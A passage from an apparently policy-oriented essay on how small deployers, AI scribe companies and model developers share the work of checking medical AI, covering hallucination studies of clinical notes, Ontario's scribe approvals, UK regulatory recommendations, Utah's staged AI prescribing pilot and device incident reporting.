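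It would do little about the misread certificate or the closed factory. The Act's main weakness in those cases is that it requires small deployers to monitor their tools but doesn't ensure that anyone can measure how the tools perform. The 2026 amendments give small developers simpler documentation and lighter quality procedures, while small deployers get mainly guidance and an easier form. A questionnaire may prompt the employment office to ask whether the tool treats disabled jobseekers fairly, but the office will still be unable to answer because it has only 30 cases a year.

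## Products built on general-purpose models

The employment office bought its ranking tool from one company, but the language model inside it came from another. Many AI products are now built this way, which makes checks harder for both developers and deployers. A model developer may sell access to thousands of companies and can't test uses it has never heard of. The deployer can't inspect the model. The product company between them writes the model's instructions and can introduce faults of its own. The model developer may also replace the model after the deployer has finished its checks.

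A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model may have no more resources than its customers. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that small businesses selling AI services may lack the power, access or ability to deal with every risk in those services.

### The chain behind a consultation note

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the doctor to check. Suppose a general practice with three doctors buys one. The scribe company built it on another developer's language model, and the practice's records supplier connects it to the patients' files.

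The model developer can test the model only in general terms. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual medical tests, which consist of exam-style questions, do not measure how well a model summarises. A model with excellent medical knowledge may still leave a patient's allergy out of a note. The developer has to assume that each product company will test its own use, so a model's tendency to invent plausible details can reach that company.

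Most of Asgari's team worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, and their study illustrates what a scribe company can test. They generated 450 notes from 25 mock GP consultations, using 18 combinations of instructions and software for each consultation. Doctors then compared every sentence of the notes with the transcripts.

They found that 1.47% of the sentences had no basis in the transcript. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there was one invention for every 2.4 notes, and one that could have affected diagnosis or treatment for about every five notes. About 30% of the inventions were negations, such as a note recording the absence of a symptom that the patient reported. Serious omissions were more than three times as common as serious inventions. These averages include versions that the team rejected.

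The instructions given to the model made a large difference to the number of errors. One version produced 4 serious inventions and 24 serious omissions in 25 notes. The team rewrote it, telling the model among other things to include all important negations, and the counts fell to 1 invention and 10 omissions. Another version, which first extracted the facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from those facts, produced 25 serious inventions and 47 serious omissions. A model developer testing only the model would not have seen these differences.

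One serious invention in 25 notes is a promising result, but with so few notes the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The team also started from written transcripts, so their figures exclude speech recognition errors. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026) found that speech software still makes mistakes with drug names, measurements and negations. If it drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the note can be false even if the language model summarises the transcript perfectly.

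Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) blamed some errors in the drafts on accents and unclear audio, and others on having several people in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's.

### Outside tests of finished scribes

The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who did not know who or what had written each note scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The clinicians worked from recordings and had no other patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual.

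According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes struggled most with the noise and the masks. Five visits are too few to separate the effect of an accent from the difficulty of the case.

Ontario tested AI scribes before adding suppliers to an approved list for the province's health professionals. Each supplier ran two simulated consultations through its product and sent in the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 9 of the 20 approved scribes invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one of the tests.

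These suppliers passed because accuracy made up only 4% of the score, and a supplier could get zero for it and still qualify. A presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests covered scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Newer scribes may well make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't excuse the scoring. The evaluators had found the faults, and a small practice choosing from the list could reasonably have assumed that a scribe had to get the drug right to be listed.

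### From the draft to the record

The records supplier tests whether each note reaches the right patient's file, because staff who copy and paste between two programs can misfile notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* therefore treats a connection to the records system as essential. But the supplier assumes that a doctor has checked the content, so a working connection will deliver false diagnoses as reliably as true ones. If the scribe also suggests diagnostic codes, other software may use a wrong code. For example, a false diabetes code could raise the patient's score on a heart-risk calculator.

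Doctors make the last check on clinical notes drafted by AI. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan.

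In the supplier's data on 960 notes from the pilot, doctors left 14.9% of drafts completely unchanged. If they left drafts with serious errors unchanged at the same rate, about 8 notes in every 1,000 would have entered the record with a serious error. The true figure could be lower if doctors were more likely to leave good drafts unchanged, or higher if they edited some notes but missed the errors.

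If an interpreter mistranslates what a patient says and an AI scribe copies the mistake into the note, a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language will find it almost impossible to spot, because the note matches what the doctor heard. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated visits that included 20 interpreter mistakes. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in translating what the patient said.

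The three-doctor practice could still copy the Davis method and ask each doctor to rate 20 drafts. If serious errors were as common as at Davis, there would be a 96% chance of at least one in the 60 drafts, though the doctors would still have to recognise it. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, not counting time spent reading the note, yet most of the Davis doctors rated fewer than 20 drafts.

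The scribe company could also build a review prompt into every copy of its product, much as Snowflake eventually did with secure logins. The software would refuse to save a note until the doctor confirmed having read it, as the Auditor General recommended for Ontario. This would stop a note from going through by accident, but a tired doctor could still click "confirm" without reading.

### When the model changes

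Suppose the practice rates its 60 drafts in March and is satisfied. In June the model developer releases a new version and the scribe company switches to it. The screen looks the same, but the practice's ratings are for a product it no longer uses. The new version may well be better on average but handle one of the scribe company's instructions differently. The size of the effect is hard to predict. In Asgari's study, a change in method that was meant as an improvement produced six times as many serious inventions.

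Unlike the small hospital waiting for sepsis cases, the practice has plenty of notes for a repeat check, but it lacks the time to review them. To have an 80% chance of noticing that serious errors had doubled from 5% to 10% of notes, the doctors would need to review about 430 notes from before the update and 430 from after it. They would write that many in little more than a week, but reviewing each set would take 36 hours at five minutes a note.

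The scribe company can do this far more cheaply. Before releasing each new version, it can run a fixed set of recordings through it and compare the output with notes that doctors have already checked. It can also track how much doctors edit the drafts. If doctors at hundreds of practices suddenly correct twice as many words, something has probably gone wrong, but a fall in editing could mean either better drafts or less careful reading.

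None of this works if the scribe company doesn't know that the model has changed. Model developers often let customers stay on a particular version for a time, so a scribe company can choose when to switch. In a letter to NHS organisations (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026), NHS England and the device regulator advise buyers to secure contract rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including model updates. A three-doctor practice will usually get these rights only if the supplier's standard terms include them.

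### What the UK regulator leaves to users

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, settled the legal status of many scribes on 29 July 2026. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) says a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for conditions mentioned aloud, with a clinician reviewing the result. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, or orders tests by itself, is a medical device.

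As with other software near the boundary of device law, the maker's claims can decide whether a product counts as a device. A scribe that only summarises becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't change this if the maker makes medical claims elsewhere.

This decision reversed earlier NHS advice that a product using generative AI to summarise was probably a medical device. NHS England had also required suppliers on its national register of scribes to hold at least a Class I registration, the lowest class. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that software which decides what belongs in a summary can influence a doctor's decisions, and that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts.

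The change probably removes little testing before sale. Makers generally declare Class I products compliant themselves, and NHS England checks only that suppliers' entries on its register are complete. More is lost after sale, because the law requires makers of medical devices to monitor how their products perform. A scribe company outside device law can still do this monitoring, but a customer that wants to rely on it now needs a contract that requires it.

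The NHS safety standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device, so the scribe company and the practice must still each write a safety case. Larger NHS organisations often fail to do this. NHS England suggests asking integrated care boards for help, but the boards have few safety officers to spare.

For products that are not medical devices, the MHRA's guidance only advises users to consider what information and practices they need. Under its joint letter with NHS England, users must review and approve anything an AI scribe produces before relying on it for patient care, and organisations must train users, monitor the risks and watch for new functions that could turn the product into a device. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Doctors who review notes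 one at a time can correct a wrong dose, but they are unlikely to discover that a scribe gets the same drug wrong across the country.

Patient Safety Learning says the regulator received only five safety reports about these tools in the year to early May, and that experts attributed the low number to low awareness and lack of time. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has since opened an inquiry into scribes in hospitals. Its report is expected in summer 2027, according to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*.

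### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case for checking safety in context. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their clearest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lead people to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it never sees the web page. The model could therefore refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails.

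Some errors in AI-drafted medical notes can't be detected from the recording of the visit. If a draft includes "No masses found", the doctor may have examined the patient in silence, or the model may have invented the finding. The recording may be identical in both cases, so only someone who was in the room can tell. Testing the model also can't establish whether the practice's doctors read their drafts.

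But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the harm comes from people relying on wrong medical or legal advice, which is closer to the problem with scribes. Cullen O'Keefe argues in a short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket rules don't help decide which.

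Some hazards clearly call for work on the model. Its developer can test whether it tends to invent facts in long summaries, can be hijacked by hidden text, or gives dangerous help with weapons, and can retrain it if the results are bad. A general practice using a product built on the model could do little about any of these hazards.

Other hazards become visible only across many customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and recognise misuse that no single request would reveal. Accidental faults can show up in the same way. If doctors at each of 200 practices correct the same drug name twice a month, the error looks minor to each practice, but the scribe company sees 400 corrections a month. The model developer may see none of them, because medical records are confidential and its contract may forbid it from reading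 them.

| Fault | Model developer | Scribe company | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tends to invent details | Can measure it and retrain the model | Can measure it in notes | Sees occasional examples |
| The product's instructions cause omissions | Cannot see it | Can find it by comparing notes with recordings | Sees occasional examples |
| The scribe misunderstands a local accent | Can find it only if it tests speech with that accent | Can find it if its recordings include that accent | Likely to notice |
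| Doctors approve drafts without reading them | Cannot see it | Can suspect it from editing data | Can find it by asking and watching |
| An update makes notes worse | Knows about the update but not its effect on notes | Can find it by re-running old recordings | Unlikely to notice a moderate change |
| Someone spreads misuse across several products | Can find it if it may monitor requests | Sees only its own part | Cannot see it |

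Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the accent and the unread drafts, while the case for checking models is strongest for the first and last rows. Even where the model developer is best placed, it can still make simple set-up mistakes despite its money and expertise. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a configuration error had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the internet, although it had told the models they were in a simulation.

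The scribe company can find more of these faults than either of the others because it has both the recordings and the finished notes. Before buying, the practice could ask which recordings the company reruns after each update and what it found last time. A doctor doesn't need technical training to ask this or to be wary of a company that can't answer.

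## Checks shared between deployers and reports back to developers

A three-doctor practice can ask a scribe company what it tests, but it has no way to confirm the answer. It would get better evidence if many deployers shared one independent test, or if each could use what the others had found.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who usually pays | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
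| Shared laboratory | The product, and records from several hospitals | The developer, or hospitals through fees | Results for each test site | The laboratory wants repeat business, and the next hospital may differ from the test sites |
| Large hospital helps small ones | The large hospital's experts and the small one's records | A parent health system, a grant or a fee | A local validation, or advice on doing one | The large hospital's own work comes first |
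| Central assessment with a short local check | The developer's evidence and a few tests at each site | A national or regional body, plus staff time at each site | An approval and a local result | A poor assessment misleads everyone, and sites skip the local part |
| Library of safety cases | Documents from developers and deployers | A public body | A list of hazards to adapt | Staff copy it without checking |

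### Shared testing laboratories

In late 2023, a group of researchers and US health officials proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include large hospitals and technology companies, took up the idea. A laboratory would run a product on past records from several hospitals and report how well it performed at each. This would give a 20-bed hospital evidence on missed cases that it would need years to collect itself. The plan lost federal support in 2025, when senior officials in the new administration criticised the coalition.

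The analysis need not cost much. Stanford researchers reported in 2022 that auditing two models, one of them Epic's end-of-life index, took 115 person-hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $11,500, or $230 each if 50 hospitals split the bill. But the work took eight to ten months, and Stanford's clinicians most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as obstacles. A laboratory can reuse its code for every customer but still needs usable records from each test site.

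Many hospitals would struggle to supply them. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey in which 93% of health systems were deploying AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. The survey covered whole health systems, so independent hospitals are probably worse off.

Results also transfer only partly from one site to another. Suppose a laboratory tests a model at nine hospitals, and a tenth hospital of the same general kind wants to know how badly the model might do there. Each of the ten is equally likely to have the worst result, so there is a 10% chance that the model will do worse at the tenth than at any of the nine. Testing at 19 hospitals would cut that chance to 5%. If all the test sites are university hospitals, though, a rural hospital can learn very little from the calculation. A laboratory that wants to serve small hospitals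 has to recruit some of them and pool their records.

Even a good report leaves deployers some work. If a laboratory published the range of cut-offs that its test sites needed, the next hospital would know not to trust the default, but it would still have to find its own cut-off.

### Who pays the tester

A laboratory that developers pay has a reason not to fail their products, because a disappointed developer can take its next product to another laboratory. CHAI's 2024 draft rules would have required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps buyers who read it, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Critics of CHAI also objected that big hospitals and technology companies would be setting tests for their smaller competitors.

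Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

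The same design could work for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, the fund would choose the laboratory, and a second laboratory would occasionally rerun the same model on the same records. Repeating a test is easier with stored data than with smoke. But the experiment changed several things at once, so a scheme that copied only the random assignment might achieve less.

Assessors from outside the teams that build and use an AI system are more independent, but they may not get to see what they need. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this trade-off in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* but still prefer outside assessors. In their method, assessors interview everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects, and score both the development process and its results against a list of good practices. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging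 tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, found problems specific to each, and then interviewed six experts. But they were testing their own method, and two cases can't show how many faults it would miss.

An outside body can also assess the hospital instead of the product. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025. It asks hospitals to set up governance for AI, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety events. A certification followed in June 2026. The scheme's leaders told Olsen (2026), in the interview *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that it should suit everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics.

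Certification could raise coverage by giving hospitals that want the certificate a reason to do the checks, but it does not provide staff to do them. If assessors accept a brief written policy from a rural clinic and a full validation from a university hospital, similar certificates will represent very different amounts of checking.

### Large hospitals that help small ones

A small hospital in a health system can often rely on the system's main hospital to test its models, but an independent hospital has to get that help elsewhere.

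The Health AI Partnership, a group of health organisations led from Duke University, runs a network that offers training and technical help to organisations with few resources. Members bring the products they are considering and learn how to assess them. Teaching a clinic to assess a product takes longer than giving it a finished report, but the clinic can then repeat the check after an update.

Reusing reviews makes such help practical. Suppose a large hospital supports 20 small ones that all use the same five products, and a full review takes 60 hours, about half of Stanford's total for two models. Reviewing every product separately at every site would take 6,000 hours a year, or about three and a half full-time staff. If the large hospital reviewed each product once and then spent ten hours on it at each site, this would take 1,300 hours, less than one full-time post.

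The US has paid for something similar before. From 2010, 62 regional extension centres used more than $600 million of federal money to help over 100,000 primary care providers, many of them in small practices, adopt electronic records. That is roughly $6,000 per provider. The centres show that outside experts can reach small practices on a national scale, though it is easier to confirm that software has been installed than that its faults have been found.

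Large hospitals have conflicts of interest too. A large hospital may have built a competing model, invested in the product, or be competing with the small hospital for patients. More often, I suspect, it is busy and finishes its own work before getting to the small hospital's request.

### One assessment and a short local check

The NHS compliance researchers favour this kind of division. In August 2026, they called for a model "combining centralised assessment with local risk management", as quoted by BMJ Group. A national team would examine the product, and each trust would then deal only with the risks that its own wards and staff create. The researchers also want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to enforce the safety standards.

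The local part can be short if the central team decides what it contains. For a sepsis alert, it could consist of the five checks from the earlier list of assumptions. The central team would supply the instructions and state which results should stop the launch.

Central checks can fail, as they did when suppliers got onto Ontario's list of approved AI scribes despite serious errors in their test notes. A practice that relied on the list was arguably worse off than one that knew nobody had tested the products. If the list had included each supplier's errors, practices could have judged the products for themselves.

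Deployers may not do the local part of the check, and for most deployments in England they don't, despite the legal duty. The supplier could prevent this by making the software require the result before further use. For example, an AI scribe could require the practice to rate its first 20 notes before producing more. Staff could still make up ratings, but they could no longer skip the check by forgetting it.

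### A library of safety cases

Oskrochi and colleagues have also proposed a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for NHS organisations to share their own. Deployers often lack the manufacturer's safety case. If the manufacturer had to file it once before selling to the NHS, every customer could read it without asking.

Sharing the deployers' documents would save more time. Suppose 50 trusts use the same product and each spends five days on a safety case, 250 days in total. If one trust instead spent ten days writing a thorough version and the other 49 each spent two days adapting it, the total would be 108 days. A safety officer with less than three days per product could also realistically spend two days on a safety case, but not five.

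Trusts already copy safety cases, and a library would make copying easier, so the shared document should leave local questions for each trust to answer. It could list "nobody sees the alert at night" as a hazard and require the trust to name the person on each ward who will see it. This fits the researchers' 2026 proposals, which include identifying standard hazards and their causes, because hazards are often common to many trusts even when the safeguards differ.

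A library also needs someone to maintain it. When a manufacturer changes its product, 50 adapted safety cases may go out of date on the same day, and the database should send an alert to all 50 trusts.

### The UK National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It concluded that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026).

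The commission's reasoning starts from local faults and later changes. AI products may "perform differently in different settings", it writes in a passage quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, and they depend on the data, people and organisations around them. A one-time approval can't cover all that. Of those who answered the commission's call for evidence, 65% thought that monitoring after sale needed to improve. The call drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), but respondents to such calls are not a random sample.

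The commission recommends a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. This is meant to keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. Small practices can rarely negotiate, so they would probably benefit most if a national body wrote the standard terms.

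Health departments would also develop an AI readiness toolkit tailored to specific medical products. Providers would use it to judge whether they could deploy a product safely and what controls they needed. Those that shared their methods would gain access to a collection of other providers' methods. This would give capable hospitals a reason to contribute, but a practice with nothing to share should get access too, since it needs the material most.

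For products already in use, the commission wants more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report falling performance and new risks. It also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report problems to the MHRA, and to let the regulator fine manufacturers that break the rules. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to search for safety information on a specific device, including adverse incidents. The commission also suggests that some products in the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant, may need more oversight before use.

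Several organisations doubt that sharing responsibility is enough. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a response to the commission's earlier findings, argues that the biggest risk is "poorly defined responsibility" and asks for separate roles for manufacturers, NHS England, providers and clinicians. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, fears clinicians will bear the liability for AI errors. Medical Protection also points out that the commission made no recommendation on product liability law. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at all.

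MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Some commitments are still tentative. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them, and a promise to explore staged authorisation. A small hospital can't know what help it will get until the government publishes a full timetable, with a responsible body for each recommendation, which should follow by spring 2027.

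The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers and healthcare organisations to try out new ways of regulating AI. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that this phase will test how to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them.

### Releasing a product in stages

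Staged authorisation would let the NHS use a promising product before the evidence is complete, under close supervision and tight limits. The commission compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. If the product performed well, the MHRA would grant it a fuller authorisation.

The product would start in organisations that can show they are ready for AI. Commissioners considered accrediting such providers at a meeting in March 2026, according to the MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026). This makes sense for safety because a hospital with good monitoring is more likely to notice a problem. But the evidence for full authorisation would then come from the hospitals that least resemble thinly resourced ones. The MHRA could require the last supervised stage to include a few small sites, with the developer or a larger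 hospital doing their monitoring.

Utah began a staged release in October 2026. In a one-year pilot, Nolla Health's AI can write first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong choice could do.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes supervision that relaxes in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription and can stop any error they spot before it reaches the patient. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions afterwards, so some errors may reach patients before they are corrected. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

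### What the reviews can detect

If a physician finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If the error rate is p, the chance of 100 correct decisions is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a higher rate would be unlikely to produce a clean record. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer for samples of 100 or more.

| Cases reviewed without an error | The true rate could still be as high as | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1% |
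|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% |

The reviews up to the 500th patient are therefore enough to reveal an error that affects one patient in 100, provided the physician recognises it. If the physician spots only 70% of errors, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 4%.

Errors confined to one group are harder to find. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which acne can look different. Correct decisions for all 10 would still be compatible with an error rate of 26% in that group. The pilot could keep the stricter review for each group until enough of its members had used the service.

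The weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect when performance gets worse. Suppose it contains 20 cases (an invented figure) and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. One error in a week is weak evidence of a change, because even at the old rate about one week in five would contain at least one error. If the physician instead raises an alarm after three or more errors in four weeks, there is a 77% chance of detecting the rise within four weeks of its start, and a 5% chance of a false alarm in any four-week period at the old rate. If the service treats 200 patients a week, about 40 patients will receive a wrong decision during those first four weeks.

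Utah's stages suit a product with a single operator like Nolla, which both developed the AI and runs the service. A hospital product would have many deployers. If 50 hospitals each contributed two of the first 100 patients, reviewers could find a common fault but would learn almost nothing about any single hospital. Reviewing 100 patients at each hospital would reveal more local faults but would take 5,000 reviews instead of 100.

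Sepsis alerts are also harder to check than prescriptions, because a missed case produces no alert for a physician to review. To find missed cases, the reviewer would have to sample patients whom the model had not flagged, and if 2% of patients have sepsis, most of those sampled would not have it.

### From one user's report to other sites

After the supervised stages end, developers depend largely on users to report faults. Suppose a rural hospital's laboratory renames its blood-count test, and the sepsis model stops receiving the result. A nurse notices that alerts have become rare and tells the IT department, which finds the missing results and contacts the supplier. The supplier checks its other customers' connections, finds the same problem at 12 more hospitals and warns them, and the fault is corrected at all 13.

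Every step can fail. If staff notice 30% of faults and report half of those internally, the hospital passes on half of the reports, and the supplier reproduces 60% of the problems passed on, only 4.5% of faults lead to a correction. These figures are invented, but they show how easily reporting could fall to the 5% assumed in the earlier comparison without any single step being especially bad.

US medical device law requires only some of these reports. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They do not have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. Doctors'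 offices may report voluntarily but do not have to.

The nurse's hospital would therefore have no legal duty to report the missing blood counts unless a patient had been seriously harmed. Even then, someone would have to connect the harm to the software. When a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, staff may blame a difficult diagnosis rather than a device failure. These duties don't cover software outside device law, including many AI scribes.

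In Britain, too, manufacturers must report serious incidents with their devices, while clinicians and patients can report through the voluntary Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA received only a handful of reports about scribes, which suggests that few of them use it.

### What the FDA's database leaves out

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviews 429 reports about devices that contain AI. It classifies 108 (25%) as possibly involving the AI itself and another 148 (35%) as having too little information to tell. A developer could probably investigate some of those 148 cases using its own logs, but another hospital reading the database could learn little from them.

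The reports also come from very few products. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and nearly all of them concerned a handful of devices. The other devices may be safe or little used, or their users may not recognise or report faults. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the database because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

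Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system is better suited to devices that break than to models whose performance declines. Anyone can describe a cracked tube, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate as the patients change may never produce an event that someone would report, since each wrong score looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital can see the decline only by comparing many scores with outcomes.

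Reports contain even less information about how people use a product. In *More than Algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) attributed 93% of 266 safety events to the device and 7% to its use. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of events, and a local fault such as a bad connection can easily cause such problems. Events involving use were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Mistakes in use may be more dangerous, or staff may report them only when a patient is hurt.

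Better forms would help with some of this. A report should give the software version, the local settings and the patient's score, and the product could fill in all three when a nurse pressed a "report a problem" button. A three-doctor practice could then send a useful report in a minute instead of an hour. The developer would still have to read it, so a contract or regulator should set a deadline for a reply.

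The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance encourages hospitals to share AI safety events without identifying themselves, so that they can report without fear of blame or lawsuits. But a developer can't inspect a local connection if it doesn't know which hospital has the problem. An intermediary that knows the hospital's identity could pass questions back and forth, then publish the finding without the name.

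A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A university hospital may have a safety team that reads every notice, but in a 20-bed hospital the email may go to a manager who left last year. For a fault such as the renamed blood count, the supplier can see which sites are affected, so instead of relying on a notice it can telephone them and show a message on the alert screen until someone restores the connection.
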